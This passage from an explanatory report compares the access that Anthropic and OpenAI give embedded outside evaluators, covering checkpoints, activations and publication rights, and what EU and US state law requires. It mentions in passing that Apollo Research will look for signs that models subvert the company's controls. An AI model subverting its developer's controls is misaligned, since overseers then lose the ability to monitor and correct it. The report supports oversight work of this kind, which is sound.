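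The companies have since agreed terms with several evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. SecureBio has a lower tier of access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

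Even METR's access excludes the model's architecture, which severely limits white-box work. An auditor who records activations at a chosen layer learns how wide the layer is, and usually how many layers there are. Anthropic could run white-box tools for METR and hide these details, but METR would then have to trust the results.

OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code and training data, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. The terms differ:

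- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models subvert the company's controls. They can query intermediate checkpoints, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, but OpenAI may withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.
- METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can sample its checkpoints. OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed.
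- Transluce gets six weeks with a handful of models and their unedited reasoning, starting in early December. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this is not comparable to "employee-like" access.
- Goodfire will analyse the models' internals during training.

Goodfire's task is the closest to the methods an outmatched auditor needs, but it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares the task to contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole but argues that it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied to similar criticism by saying that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments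 and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The table separates what the companies promised from what they agreed to and what evaluators have used on their premises.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Promised in September | Employee-like access; publication without editorial control | Employee-like access; editorial independence |
| Agreed by late November | For METR, access like that of internal risk assessors, without model architecture | Four assessments with separate limits on models, staff and publication |
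| Used | One METR evaluator for three weeks in March; six METR employees from October | Three researchers for six days in July and August |

Apollo Research can query checkpoints to compare a model's answers before and after a stage of training. The announced terms don't clearly include the access it would need to use the activation difference lens or fine-tune a checkpoint. The assessors also depend on OpenAI for a complete list of checkpoints. Their strongest protection so far is the right to describe the limits on their work in public. For example, Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

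### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act gives public authorities more access than it gives private auditors. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. That wording doesn't mention activations, but it seems broad enough to cover them.

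Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test them. NPR reports that the EU recommends outside evaluation but that no law yet requires it.

Illinois comes closest to an exception. As Charnock and colleagues note, SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party for an independent audit every year. But the audit covers compliance with the law's requirements, such as publishing a safety framework, so an auditor might complete it by reading documents and interviewing staff. California's SB 53 requires developers to write regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models and send them to the state, but this requirement doesn't give outsiders access to the models.
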